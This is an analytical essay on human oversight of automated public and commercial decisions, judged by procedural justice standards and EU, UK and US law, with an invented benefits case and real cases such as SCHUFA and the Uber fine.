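# Judging Human Oversight of Automated Decisions by the Standards of Procedural Justice

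## Human oversight, recourse and the tests of a fair procedure

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor an automated system and can disregard, change or stop its outputs. Public bodies and companies use such systems to decide, or help staff decide, who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or a visa, and legislators in the European Union and elsewhere increasingly require a person to oversee the result. Whether that oversight helps the person affected by the decision is a question of procedural justice, which concerns how fairly an authority reaches a decision rather than whether the decision itself is fair. An affected person needs recourse, a practical way to make someone reconsider a wrong decision and correct it in time.

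Administrative lawyers and psychologists have each developed standards for a fair procedure, and three of these can serve as tests of human oversight. Voice means that the affected person can present facts and arguments to someone who must consider them and can act on them. Neutrality means that the reviewer decides on the merits, applies consistent standards, has no stake in the result and does not defer unduly to the system. Explanation means that the affected person receives reasons specific enough to check the decision and challenge it.

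In an invented case, Helen Marsh receives a monthly payment from a benefits agency. The agency uses a system that compares claims with employers' payroll records and recommends which payments to suspend. In March a former employer pays Marsh two months' wages that it has owed her since the autumn. The system counts the whole sum as March income, which puts her over the limit, and recommends suspension. A caseworker opens the file, sees that the payroll record shows the sum and that the sum exceeds the limit, and approves the suspension. The agency writes to Marsh that it has suspended her payment after a change in her income and that a member of staff checked the decision.

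The caseworker did check. But the case depends on when Marsh earned the money, and the only evidence of that is a payslip she has, which nobody asked to see. The check gave her some protection before she knew she needed it, because the caseworker would presumably have stopped a suspension based on another woman's payroll record. Once the payment has stopped, the check is over, and she has nobody to send the payslip to.

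### Checking an output and reconsidering a decision

People use "oversight" for the work of two officials. A first reviewer checks the system's output before the decision takes effect, and an appeal reviewer reconsiders the decision if the affected person challenges it. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes both in public benefits programmes, where eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's determinations and hearing officers heard claimants who objected.

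First review helps the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, control its risks. Some of these overlap with the affected person's, since wrongful suspensions can bring litigation, but others do not. The federal government pursued Colorado for more than ten million dollars in food stamps that the state's automated system had overpaid, and a deployer in that position has reason to tell its first reviewers to look hardest for overpayments. Citron expected a similar imbalance in the automated matching behind the American "No Fly" list. She argued that officials might well study the matching rules if a terrorist slipped through, but would probably leave them alone if the system flagged a four-year-old child.

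Reconsideration begins with the affected person's objection, so it can bring in information that the file lacks. An agency can do the checking well and still offer no reconsideration. Suppose that the invented agency's system recommends 1,000 suspensions a month, that 100 of them are wrong, and that the first reviewers override 80 of those 100. Their detection rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that they override, is 80%, which might satisfy an auditor who looked only at first review. Suppose also that the agency has no appeal reviewer, only a telephone line whose staff cannot reopen a case. Twenty people a month then lose a payment they are entitled to and cannot get it back. Better checking would reduce that number, but anyone whose case was still missed would have no way to recover the payment.

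Those 20 people are not a random group either, because first reviewers work from the file and will tend to miss errors that the file does not reveal, like the date of Marsh's wages. Often only the affected person can point these out. But reconsideration cannot replace first review either, because it helps only people who come forward, and poor notice, as Citron warned, discourages some people from asking for a hearing.

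First review can also fail when officials still carry it out. Colorado launched its Benefits Management System in September 2004. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its determinations, but the system still produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The state's food stamp error rate rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Citron attributed much of the reviewers' weakness to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it, and concluded that a system with such reviewers differs little in practice from a fully automated one.

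Her own account supports another possible explanation, that at least some workers saw the mistakes but could not easily overrule the system. Colorado's workers entered fictitious data to get around errors they knew about. The error rates cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they do not record whether workers noticed the errors that got through. An assessor would need to know which explanation applies, because training may help reviewers who trust the system too much but will not help those who have no power to override it.

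### Where the three tests come from

The psychological study of fair procedure took shape in the 1970s with the work of the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They found that people in a dispute judge the procedure as well as the verdict, and they distinguished process control from decision control. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is a say in the outcome. Marsh would have process control if she could send in her payslip before the agency stopped the payment, and decision control if the agency could not stop it without her agreement. No benefits agency could run if it needed claimants' agreement to stop payments, so a claimant can reasonably demand only process control.

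According to the survey *Organizational Justice*, Thibaut and Walker saw process control as a way for disputants to try to influence the outcome by voicing their concerns. Sevier (2019), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, notes that Thibaut and Walker also counted factual truth among the primary aims of legal dispute resolution.

Gerald Leventhal shifted the study of procedural justice from disputes to the allocation of resources, which is closer to what a benefits agency does. He proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure. They are broader than the three tests, and the table shows where an assessor of human oversight can apply each one.

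| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | Where an assessor can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Deciders apply the same standards to different people and at different times | Neutrality |
| Bias suppression | Deciders have no personal stake and do not cling to a view they formed beforehand | Neutrality |
| Accuracy | Deciders rely on good information | Voice, for facts missing from the file; explanation, for wrong facts in it |
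| Correctability | Someone can change or reverse a bad decision | The correction of errors |
| Representativeness | The procedure reflects the concerns of the groups it affects | Voice, in part |
| Ethicality | The procedure meets basic moral standards, such as the avoidance of deception | Partly explanation, since false reasons deceive |

Tom Tyler, a psychologist whose work dominates the later literature, arrived at a shorter list: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. He and his colleagues also gave a different account of why procedure matters. As Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) summarise it in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a study of AI in the courts, people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of whether they count as members of the community. This would explain why a person can value a hearing even when it changes nothing. Some philosophers who build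 on this research go further and define voice as attentive listening by the authority, even if the speaker cannot affect the outcome. That definition is too weak for judging recourse, because the staff on the invented agency's telephone line could meet it just by listening attentively.

The requirement that someone with power over a decision should hear the person it affects comes from law. Courts have developed a right to be heard, a rule against bias and, to a varying extent, a duty to give reasons, which are known as due process in the United States, procedural fairness in Australia and natural justice in England. The right to be heard applies to decisions about individuals. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the United States Supreme Court required a hearing for people whom a city had taxed on facts particular to them. Seven years later, it refused a hearing to people who objected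 to an across-the-board tax, because it is impractical to hear everyone affected by a general rule. The Court confirmed in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the right covers decisions about an individual's welfare payments.

Under the rule against bias, courts generally disqualify a decider who has a financial interest in the case or a personal connection with a party. Citron observed that the existing rule would not disqualify a hearing officer merely for believing that computers rarely err. The definition of neutrality above therefore also mentions undue deference.

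Courts have closely linked the duty to give reasons to people's ability to challenge a decision. In *Vargas v. Trainor* (1974), a federal appeals court held that a notice to benefits recipients violated due process because it did not explain why the agency was reducing their benefits. The court was also concerned that people tend to assume a government agency has acted correctly, so a recipient who is given no reasons may never suspect an error.

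### Citron's technological due process

Citron's 2008 article is an early and unusually complete application of these legal standards to automated decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) also places it among the early arguments. Her central point concerns the distinction between individual decisions and general rules. Programmers who turn a benefits policy into code have to interpret it, and when they misread it, they in effect make a new rule that no legislature approved and the public had no chance to comment on. The system then applies that rule to one person at a time, so each result looks like an individual decision. A claimant who receives a wrong result cannot tell whether the agency made a mistake about her own facts or is applying a mistaken rule to everyone.

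The distinction affects recourse. If Marsh's agency had recorded the wrong sum, an appeal reviewer could correct the record. But if a programmer has written the code to always count back pay in the month it is paid, contrary to the agency's policy, a reviewer who checks Marsh's sums against the system's rule will find that they agree, and the check will not reveal the error.

For individuals, Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, from which the agency could write a proper notice. Hearing officers would receive training on automation bias and would have to explain in detail any reliance on the system's findings. For the rules, she wanted agencies to usually publish the source code and to test systems against hypothetical cases with known answers, before launch and whenever policy changed. She also advised agencies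 not to automate decisions that call for discretion, such as those in which a person may plead extenuating circumstances.

The proposals have worked better as a list of what to look for than as a proven remedy. Citron supported the measures against automation bias with research from fields such as aviation, not with trials in benefits hearings. Six years later, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied the approach to scoring systems in *The Scored Society*. They kept both levels, arguing that regulators should be able to test the systems and that individuals should have a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on mistaken scores.

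### Two reasons for wanting a fair procedure

These standards all rest on two justifications. One is that fair procedures lead to more accurate decisions. Metikoš and Van Domselaar distinguish two versions of this justification. The legal economist Richard Posner held that procedures should minimize the combined cost of errors and of the proceedings themselves, so a safeguard that costs more than the errors it prevents should be dropped. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person has a right to the decision the law entitles her to, and that a wrong decision does her a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. He did not claim, however, that anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible.

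The other justification is dignity. An authority that makes a decision about a person without consulting her treats her as an object, which wrongs her even when the decision is correct. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended rights of participation on this ground.

Accuracy and dignity usually call for the same design, since a claimant who takes part often supplies the missing fact, but they can call for different ones. Suppose the invented agency's first reviewers override no correct recommendations, so that it suspends 920 payments a month, 900 rightly and 20 wrongly, and that it has money for one improvement. It could install an automatic query to employers about which months a payment covers, which would prevent 15 of the 20 errors without anyone speaking to a claimant. Or it could have a caseworker telephone all 920 people before their payments stop, which would prevent eight.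 The query is the better choice if only accuracy matters, but someone who cares about dignity will reply that the calls also give the other 912 people, including the 900 whose payments the agency was right to stop, a chance to answer before losing an income.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar trace in detail a similar disagreement over explanations. Engineers can often give a plausible explanation of a complex system's output without being able to show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system did. On the accuracy view, an unfaithful explanation is close to useless, because the affected person will argue against factors that played little part in the result. On the dignity view, it may be enough. The argument is that judges do not disclose the moods and habits of mind that influence them, yet litigants can still engage with the reasons judges give.

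That comparison works better for courts than for benefits offices. A judge who uses an AI tool still writes a judgment and answers for its reasons. A first reviewer who approves a recommendation may have no reasoning of her own to offer, and if the account of the system's reasoning is also unfaithful, the claimant has no real reasons to dispute. Metikoš and Van Domselaar prefer a theory that values participation for its own sake, but they still conclude that explanations must be faithful, even if this makes the system somewhat less accurate.

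### Felt fairness, actual fairness and the correction of errors

Felt fairness is the affected person's belief that the procedure treated her fairly. The procedure was actually fair if someone with power considered what she submitted, decided neutrally and gave her the true reasons. An organisation can produce the belief without being fair, by inviting people to speak and answering them in friendly, comprehensible language while changing nothing. Metikoš and Van Domselaar call explanations of this kind "procedural sedatives".

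Whether people feel fairly treated still matters. Abiri argues that the legitimacy of AI systems depends on whether the people subject to them recognise the power over them as rightful, that good performance alone does not secure this recognition, and that voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on it. Perceived fairness also affects recourse, because claimants who believe that nobody will listen are unlikely to appeal, and a sound appeal route that looks hopeless from outside will correct few errors. Dissatisfaction in a survey of claimants may therefore point to a real obstacle, but an assessor can learn much less from satisfaction, because people who never learned that a decision was wrong have no reason to complain about it.

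Respect, the element of Tyler's list most closely tied to feeling, has no test of its own among the three. Assessors who work from letters, files and call records can seldom observe it directly. They can observe whether anyone dealt with what the claimant submitted and whether the agency answered her question in terms she could use, which are matters of voice and explanation. Metikoš and Van Domselaar give the example of a person who asks how a system applies the benefit rules to her and receives a description of tokens and neural networks. The reply is useless as an explanation and implies that the views of people without technical knowledge are not worth hearing. Assessors also address trustworthy motives, the last of Tyler's elements, indirectly, by asking what stake a reviewer has in the result.

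This arrangement misses some insulting treatment. Colorado's system included a question about whether people seeking food stamps were beggars. An agency could ask every applicant that question, listen to the answers and explain its decisions flawlessly, and the question would still be insulting. Assessors who find such treatment should record it as a wrong in its own right, whatever they conclude about recourse.

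A larger gap is that voice, neutrality and explanation cover how an authority handles a case but not its result. An authority can satisfy all three without restoring a payment in time. Leventhal had a separate rule for correctability, and two of Citron's cases show why it is needed. An army major repeatedly filed claims for redress with the agency that ran the "No Fly" programme, but officials still pulled him aside for questioning more than fifteen times. In California, a federal database linked the wrong man to a $206,000 child-support debt, and he and his lawyer needed over two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. For someone in Marsh's position, two months without a payment could mean rent arrears or the loss of a home, and later repayment might not undo either.

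An assessor therefore has to ask a fourth question, whether the agency corrects its errors, and to measure the correction rate, which is the share of wrong decisions already in effect that the agency corrects through appeal before the harm occurs. The assessor should also check whether the agency fixes the causes of those errors. Colorado's system wrongly applied income limits to women with breast or cervical cancer who were entitled to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Although newspapers reported the error, the state's programmers took about two years to remove it from the code. During that time, a woman could have won her own appeal while the system continued to apply the same rule to other patients.

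## Finding who makes the decision and which rights apply

Before applying the tests, an assessor needs to know which step in the process settles the outcome. This may not be the step at which an official signs, because a caseworker who approves a suspension or a bank clerk who refuses a loan may only be passing on a result that a system produced earlier. The answer also affects which rights apply, since many rights against automated decisions depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision.

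### Tracing a case from data to effect

From here on, the following figures for the invented benefits agency replace the smaller ones used above. Its system recommends 10,000 suspensions a month, and 500 of these are wrong. Four first reviewers decide whether to approve each recommendation. Each reviewer has 120 hours a month for the task, so together they have 480 hours, or just under three minutes per recommendation.

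Helen Marsh's case goes through six steps:

1. Her former employer reports the back pay, and the payroll record reaches the agency.
2. The system counts the whole sum as March income and compares it with the limit.
3. The system recommends that the agency suspend her payment.
4. A first reviewer opens the file and approves the recommendation.
5. The agency stops the payment and writes to Marsh.
6. Marsh looks for someone who will reconsider the decision.

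At each step, the assessor should ask who could still change the outcome, what information that person has, and how often people in that position do change it. In Marsh's case, step 2 settles the outcome. The first reviewer can reject the recommendation, but nothing in the file gives her a reason to. If the system had instead matched Marsh with another woman's payroll record, the reviewer could have noticed the wrong date of birth, and the outcome would have stayed open until step 4. One system can therefore settle different cases at different steps. An assessor who follows a single typical file may miss this, so it is better to trace several, including some the agency later admitted were wrong.

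The share of recommendations that reviewers approve shows little, on its own, about how carefully they review. At the invented agency, perfect reviewers would approve 9,500 of the 10,000 recommendations, or 95%, and reviewers who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The two groups differ in how they treat the 500 wrong recommendations, but the overall approval rate mostly reflects the other 9,500.

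The trace should also continue past the official decision, since a flag in one database can have effects elsewhere. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, wrote to the country's tax authority about its automated selection of people as risks. It wanted the tax authority to ensure that significant consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention, and that the selection did not automatically have other significant consequences. If the invented agency's system sent its recommendations straight to a housing office, Marsh could lose help with her rent before the first reviewer opened her file.

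### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, sets out three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit easily meets the last condition.

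An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, Article 22 leaves that law to set suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble says these should in any case include human intervention and an explanation, but the preamble does not bind as the articles do. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute, so even a claimant whose case no official had handled would have to look in that statute for a right to be heard.

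The main difficulty in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), was the meaning of "decision". The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the others did. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman the Court called OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

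The German court that referred the case pointed out that, under this argument, OQ would have a right to an explanation of the score but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score as an automated decision whenever a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court as warning that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22, and as observing that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". In the terms of the trace, the Court found that SCHUFA's score settled the outcome and attached the rights to that step, although the bank sent the refusal.

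The ruling is harder to apply to the invented agency. The Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders used the scores and did not say in what share of cases a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. It also stressed that three parties were involved. The benefits agency runs the system, employs the reviewers and holds the file, so it cannot shift responsibility to a second organisation. An assessor can reasonably argue that a recommendation reviewers almost always follow is itself the decision, but the judgment does not settle the point for a single organisation. Disputes involving a single organisation are usually about whether the decision rests "solely" on automated processing.

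### What makes human involvement meaningful

European data protection regulators have long held that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person for show. Their guidelines require meaningful oversight, "rather than just a token gesture", by someone who considers all the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch regulator opened for consultation as a draft in March, turns this standard into practical questions under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The regulator published the final guidance in July. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same four factors, and a summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) indicates that the final version kept the main requirements.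 The questions and examples described here come from the March draft.

Reviewers must be able to consider facts that the algorithm did not. An algorithm might flag a sum that looks suspiciously large only because of a misplaced comma, or an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. The regulator therefore asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. If reviewers have no discretion to treat other facts as relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

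Marsh's case comes close to this, because her first reviewer only repeated the system's comparison. Whether a court would call that a token gesture probably depends on whether the reviewer could have asked Marsh for a payslip, and whether the agency expected the reviewer to do so. The draft says only that contact with the person may sometimes be necessary, and warns that a request for more information can itself be a burden.

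Reviewers also need to be competent to make the decision without the algorithm. The regulator suggests having them decide some cases before they see the output, then comparing the results.

**Technology and design.** The screen can influence a reviewer before she has read the file. A risk score in red may suggest fraud where there is none, and people tend to hold on to the first information they see. An interface that offers only "approve" or "reject" also rules out solutions an official might once have found, such as waiting a week for a document. The regulator suggests mixing in cases the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspect. It also advises organisations to go through the review process with a reviewer to see what appears on the screen, and an outside assessor would benefit from doing the same.

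On process, the regulator asks when the human reviewer becomes involved, how much time she has and whether she can really overrule the output. It sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the decision. To illustrate the question of authority, it describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an underperforming employee. He sees at once that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but nobody has ever shown him how to correct it.

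A case from Poland shows how an organisation can discourage corrections without forbidding them. Staff at public employment offices could change the result of a profiling algorithm, but their handbook told them that the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned some of them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They seldom went against the algorithm. This is evidence that reviewers can hold back from correcting a system for reasons other than trust in it, which bears on the question that Colorado's error rates left open.

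**Governance.** The organisation, not the individual reviewer, has to answer for the outcome. It should record the human role in its data protection impact assessment, which sets out in advance the risks of processing people's data. Once the system is running, the organisation can track how often reviewers reject the output, plant wrong outputs to see whether they notice, and count complaints and objections. The regulator adds that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, as the Polish staff were, so the organisation has to explain the checks carefully.

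These questions are useful to an assessor, but the regulator says that the draft is not a checklist and that how it applies depends on context. The draft mainly covers human intervention before a decision takes effect, although the regulator considers the same factors relevant when a person asks for intervention afterwards. An organisation could therefore answer every question well and still have nobody Marsh could send her payslip to.

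Public bodies can struggle even to show that the first kind of review takes place. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised that they may select cases for scrutiny automatically without a specific statute, provided that they first deal with the risk of discrimination and that the selection leads to meaningful human assessment. In its response to the regulator's findings, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, listed one of the regulator's three serious concerns as being that such assessment did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. For the people selected, these two possibilities are very different. An assessor who finds no records cannot tell which is true, and should say so rather than assume that review took place.

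### The Uber rulings and the 2026 fine

Uber has been challenged in court over reviewers who contributed too little and before the Dutch regulator over decisions with no reviewer at all. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Two years earlier, a lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff had examined the cases, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown enough about what its reviewers knew and did. It considered their role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In related rulings, it ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers more information about automated decisions. The practical lesson for an assessor is to ask the deployer for evidence of what its reviewers contribute, since employing reviewers proves very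 little about their influence on decisions.

The regulator's case began with a different group. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 drivers who had come to it. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 17 August 2026, it decided to fine the company €824,990,000 and made the decision public four days later.

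The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected possible fraud, and could permanently deactivate those with persistently low ratings. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours, which could inflate a fare, and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without meaning to complete them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers the decisions were automated, which breached the GDPR's information duties in Articles 13 and 14.

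Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It also said few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, deactivations on other grounds, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The regulator accepts that the conduct has since stopped.

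Uber has appealed, so the findings are not final. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Even if the fine is upheld, it may not clarify how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found that there was none. The appeal could still raise that question through the disputed permanent deactivations. If Uber shows that a person took part in them, the court will have to consider whether that person decided anything.

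Recourse in this case was also slow. The drivers complained in 2020 about the suspension of accounts they needed for their income, and the regulator decided six years later. The fine does not repay the drivers, and Reuters reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation. Enforcement on this scale may well change how other companies treat people, but the drivers needed someone to review their suspensions within the week.

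### How a human signature can remove rights

The Dutch regulator points out that if a person intervenes meaningfully, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Its safeguards then do not apply either, including the right under the contract and consent exceptions to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. There is also no duty to provide information about the decision's logic, at least in the form the GDPR prescribes for solely automated decisions.

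In this respect, the law treats a check before the decision as a substitute for a challenge after it, even for people whose errors the reviewers miss. Suppose the four first reviewers at the invented agency override 400 of the 500 wrong recommendations. By most standards that is meaningful review, so the other 100 people lose their payments and cannot rely on Article 22. If the reviewers had approved everything unread, all 500 would have lost their payments, but they could have argued that the agency had made automated decisions about them and had to meet the conditions for doing so.

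There is a reasonable case for the rule. Article 22 deals with the particular danger of machines deciding alone. Officials also make wrong decisions without computers, and people can challenge those through whatever appeal the law already provides. This often works for public benefits, since many countries give claimants an administrative appeal regardless of how the agency reached its decision. An assessor should look for that appeal before concluding that someone has no recourse.

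The answer is weaker for a driver or a loan applicant, who may have no comparable appeal against a private company. It also assumes that the human made a fresh decision. When the reviewer sees only the data the system used, the affected person still faces the system's error, now approved by a human. The GDPR's other rights help only in part. Marsh can ask for a copy of her data, and she can ask the agency to complete its record by adding the months in which she earned the wages. But correcting the record is not the same as reconsidering the decision, and the right to correct data does not expressly oblige the agency to resume the payment.

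According to IO+, the EU's Platform Work Directive will also affect drivers by setting explicit limits on automated deactivation. Its rules on explanation and review also cover decisions that an automated system only supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. EU governments have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### What different laws give the affected person

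Laws elsewhere also require human involvement, but they differ in what they provide and to whom. The table compares who can expect notice that a system is involved, reasons for the decision, a human review, or a changed decision.

| Law | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | People facing solely automated decisions with significant effects | The same people, as meaningful information about the logic | The same people, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides | A right to contest under those exceptions, but no right to a different result |
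| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | People whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects | The deployer must appoint a competent overseer, but the affected person cannot demand a review | No right |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People facing significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The same people, as information about the decision | The same people, on request | A right to contest, but not to a different result |
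| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | People about whom a business uses the technology for significant decisions without human involvement | The same people, on request | People whose business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | The reviewer must have power to overturn the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People facing consequential decisions that involve the technology | People who receive an adverse decision | People who receive an adverse decision, as far as review is commercially reasonable | Reconsideration, with no guaranteed result |

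No law can sensibly promise every claimant a different result, because most challenged decisions may be right. The last column matters because a review is of little use if the reviewer cannot change the decision. California's rule on appeals is the clearest on this point, since a business that relies on the appeal must give the reviewer authority to overturn the decision. But California's rules apply to businesses, so Marsh could not use them against a public agency. Their definition of human involvement also resembles the Dutch guidance. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. A business whose staff meet that standard falls outside the rules, which leaves the same gap as in Article 22.

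The EU AI Act divides its duties between the companies that build high-risk systems and the deployers that use them. Article 14 requires builders to design systems that people can oversee and override. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell affected persons when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither article gives the affected person a right to have the decision reviewed. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when an official makes the final decision based on the system's output. This could be the more useful right for someone in Marsh's position, although it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision.

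The AI Act may not apply to her, however. It lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits, but it covers only AI systems. A program that applies fixed rules written entirely by people may fall outside the Act, and the invented agency's program, which compares wages with a limit, could be one of these. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to personal data whatever technique is used. The assessor therefore needs to find out how the system works before relying on the AI Act.

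British law used to follow Article 22 closely, but the 2025 Act allows more automation. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that organisations can now base automated decisions on their legitimate interests if they provide safeguards, including information about the decisions and a way to contest them before a human reviewer. The law firm cautions that the new rules would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK. The Act's rules still depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, so British claimants face the same gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers must actively weigh the system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it.

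Colorado's legislators also limited human review by requiring it only where commercially reasonable. It is fair that a small business should not have to hire a reviewer for every minor complaint. But review costs and errors both rise with the number of decisions, so a deployer with 10,000 cases a month and a high error rate would have the most cases to reconsider and the strongest argument that it could not afford to. The assessor should ask what the deployer counted as reasonable, and whether it considered the harm to people refused a review.

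People also need to know about these rights to use them. PPC Land reports that in research the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. An assessor should therefore check the letters people receive as well as the law. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the separate matter of what the reasons in those letters must contain.

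### Dates and pending changes

Several of these rights are not yet available or may soon change. The UK's new rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. California's requirements apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already use the technology.

The EU has postponed much of the AI Act. Its institutions adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment.

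It is less certain when Article 86 starts to apply. The original Act places it in a section on remedies in the chapter on market surveillance, separate from the high-risk duties, and set it to apply from 2 August 2026. Delaying the high-risk duties does not by itself delay a right in another chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A deployer could argue that the right covers no systems until those rules take effect, and an affected person could answer that the Act already lists the uses concerned. Before December 2027, an assessor should treat the right to an explanation under Article 86 as disputed and should not let a verdict on recourse depend on it.

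Article 22 is also under discussion. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to replace the individual right with conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would have made clear that an organisation can choose automation even when a person could have made the decision. Digital-rights groups objected. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

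The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The text of that position now counts in the negotiations, rather than the spring draft. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported on the Council's vote. Once it does, Parliament and the Council must agree on a final text. Until then, Article 22 applies in its present form.

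## Testing whether affected people are heard

A person can have a legal right to contest a decision and still have nobody listen to her. To test voice, an assessor can follow the route that someone like Helen Marsh, the claimant in the invented case, would have to take. Does she learn of the decision and that a system was involved? Does she have a channel she can use, and enough time to use it? Can she add facts the system never had? Does she reach someone who must answer them? If the agency fails her early on, nothing it does well later will help her, so the assessor should start with the notice, not the appeal office.

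### Whether the person learns of the decision

Most agencies can show that they sent a notice, but the assessor needs to know whether and when people received it. Useful evidence includes returned mail, records of which online notices people opened, and calls to a sample of people whose payments the agency stopped. If many of them first learned of the decision when they found their bank accounts empty, the notice did not work, even if the agency logged every letter as sent.

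Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. The state acknowledged a 93% error rate where no human reviewed the findings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. It had also confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings made up to August 2015 were false, and was still reviewing others. The state had compounded the errors by automatically charging large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

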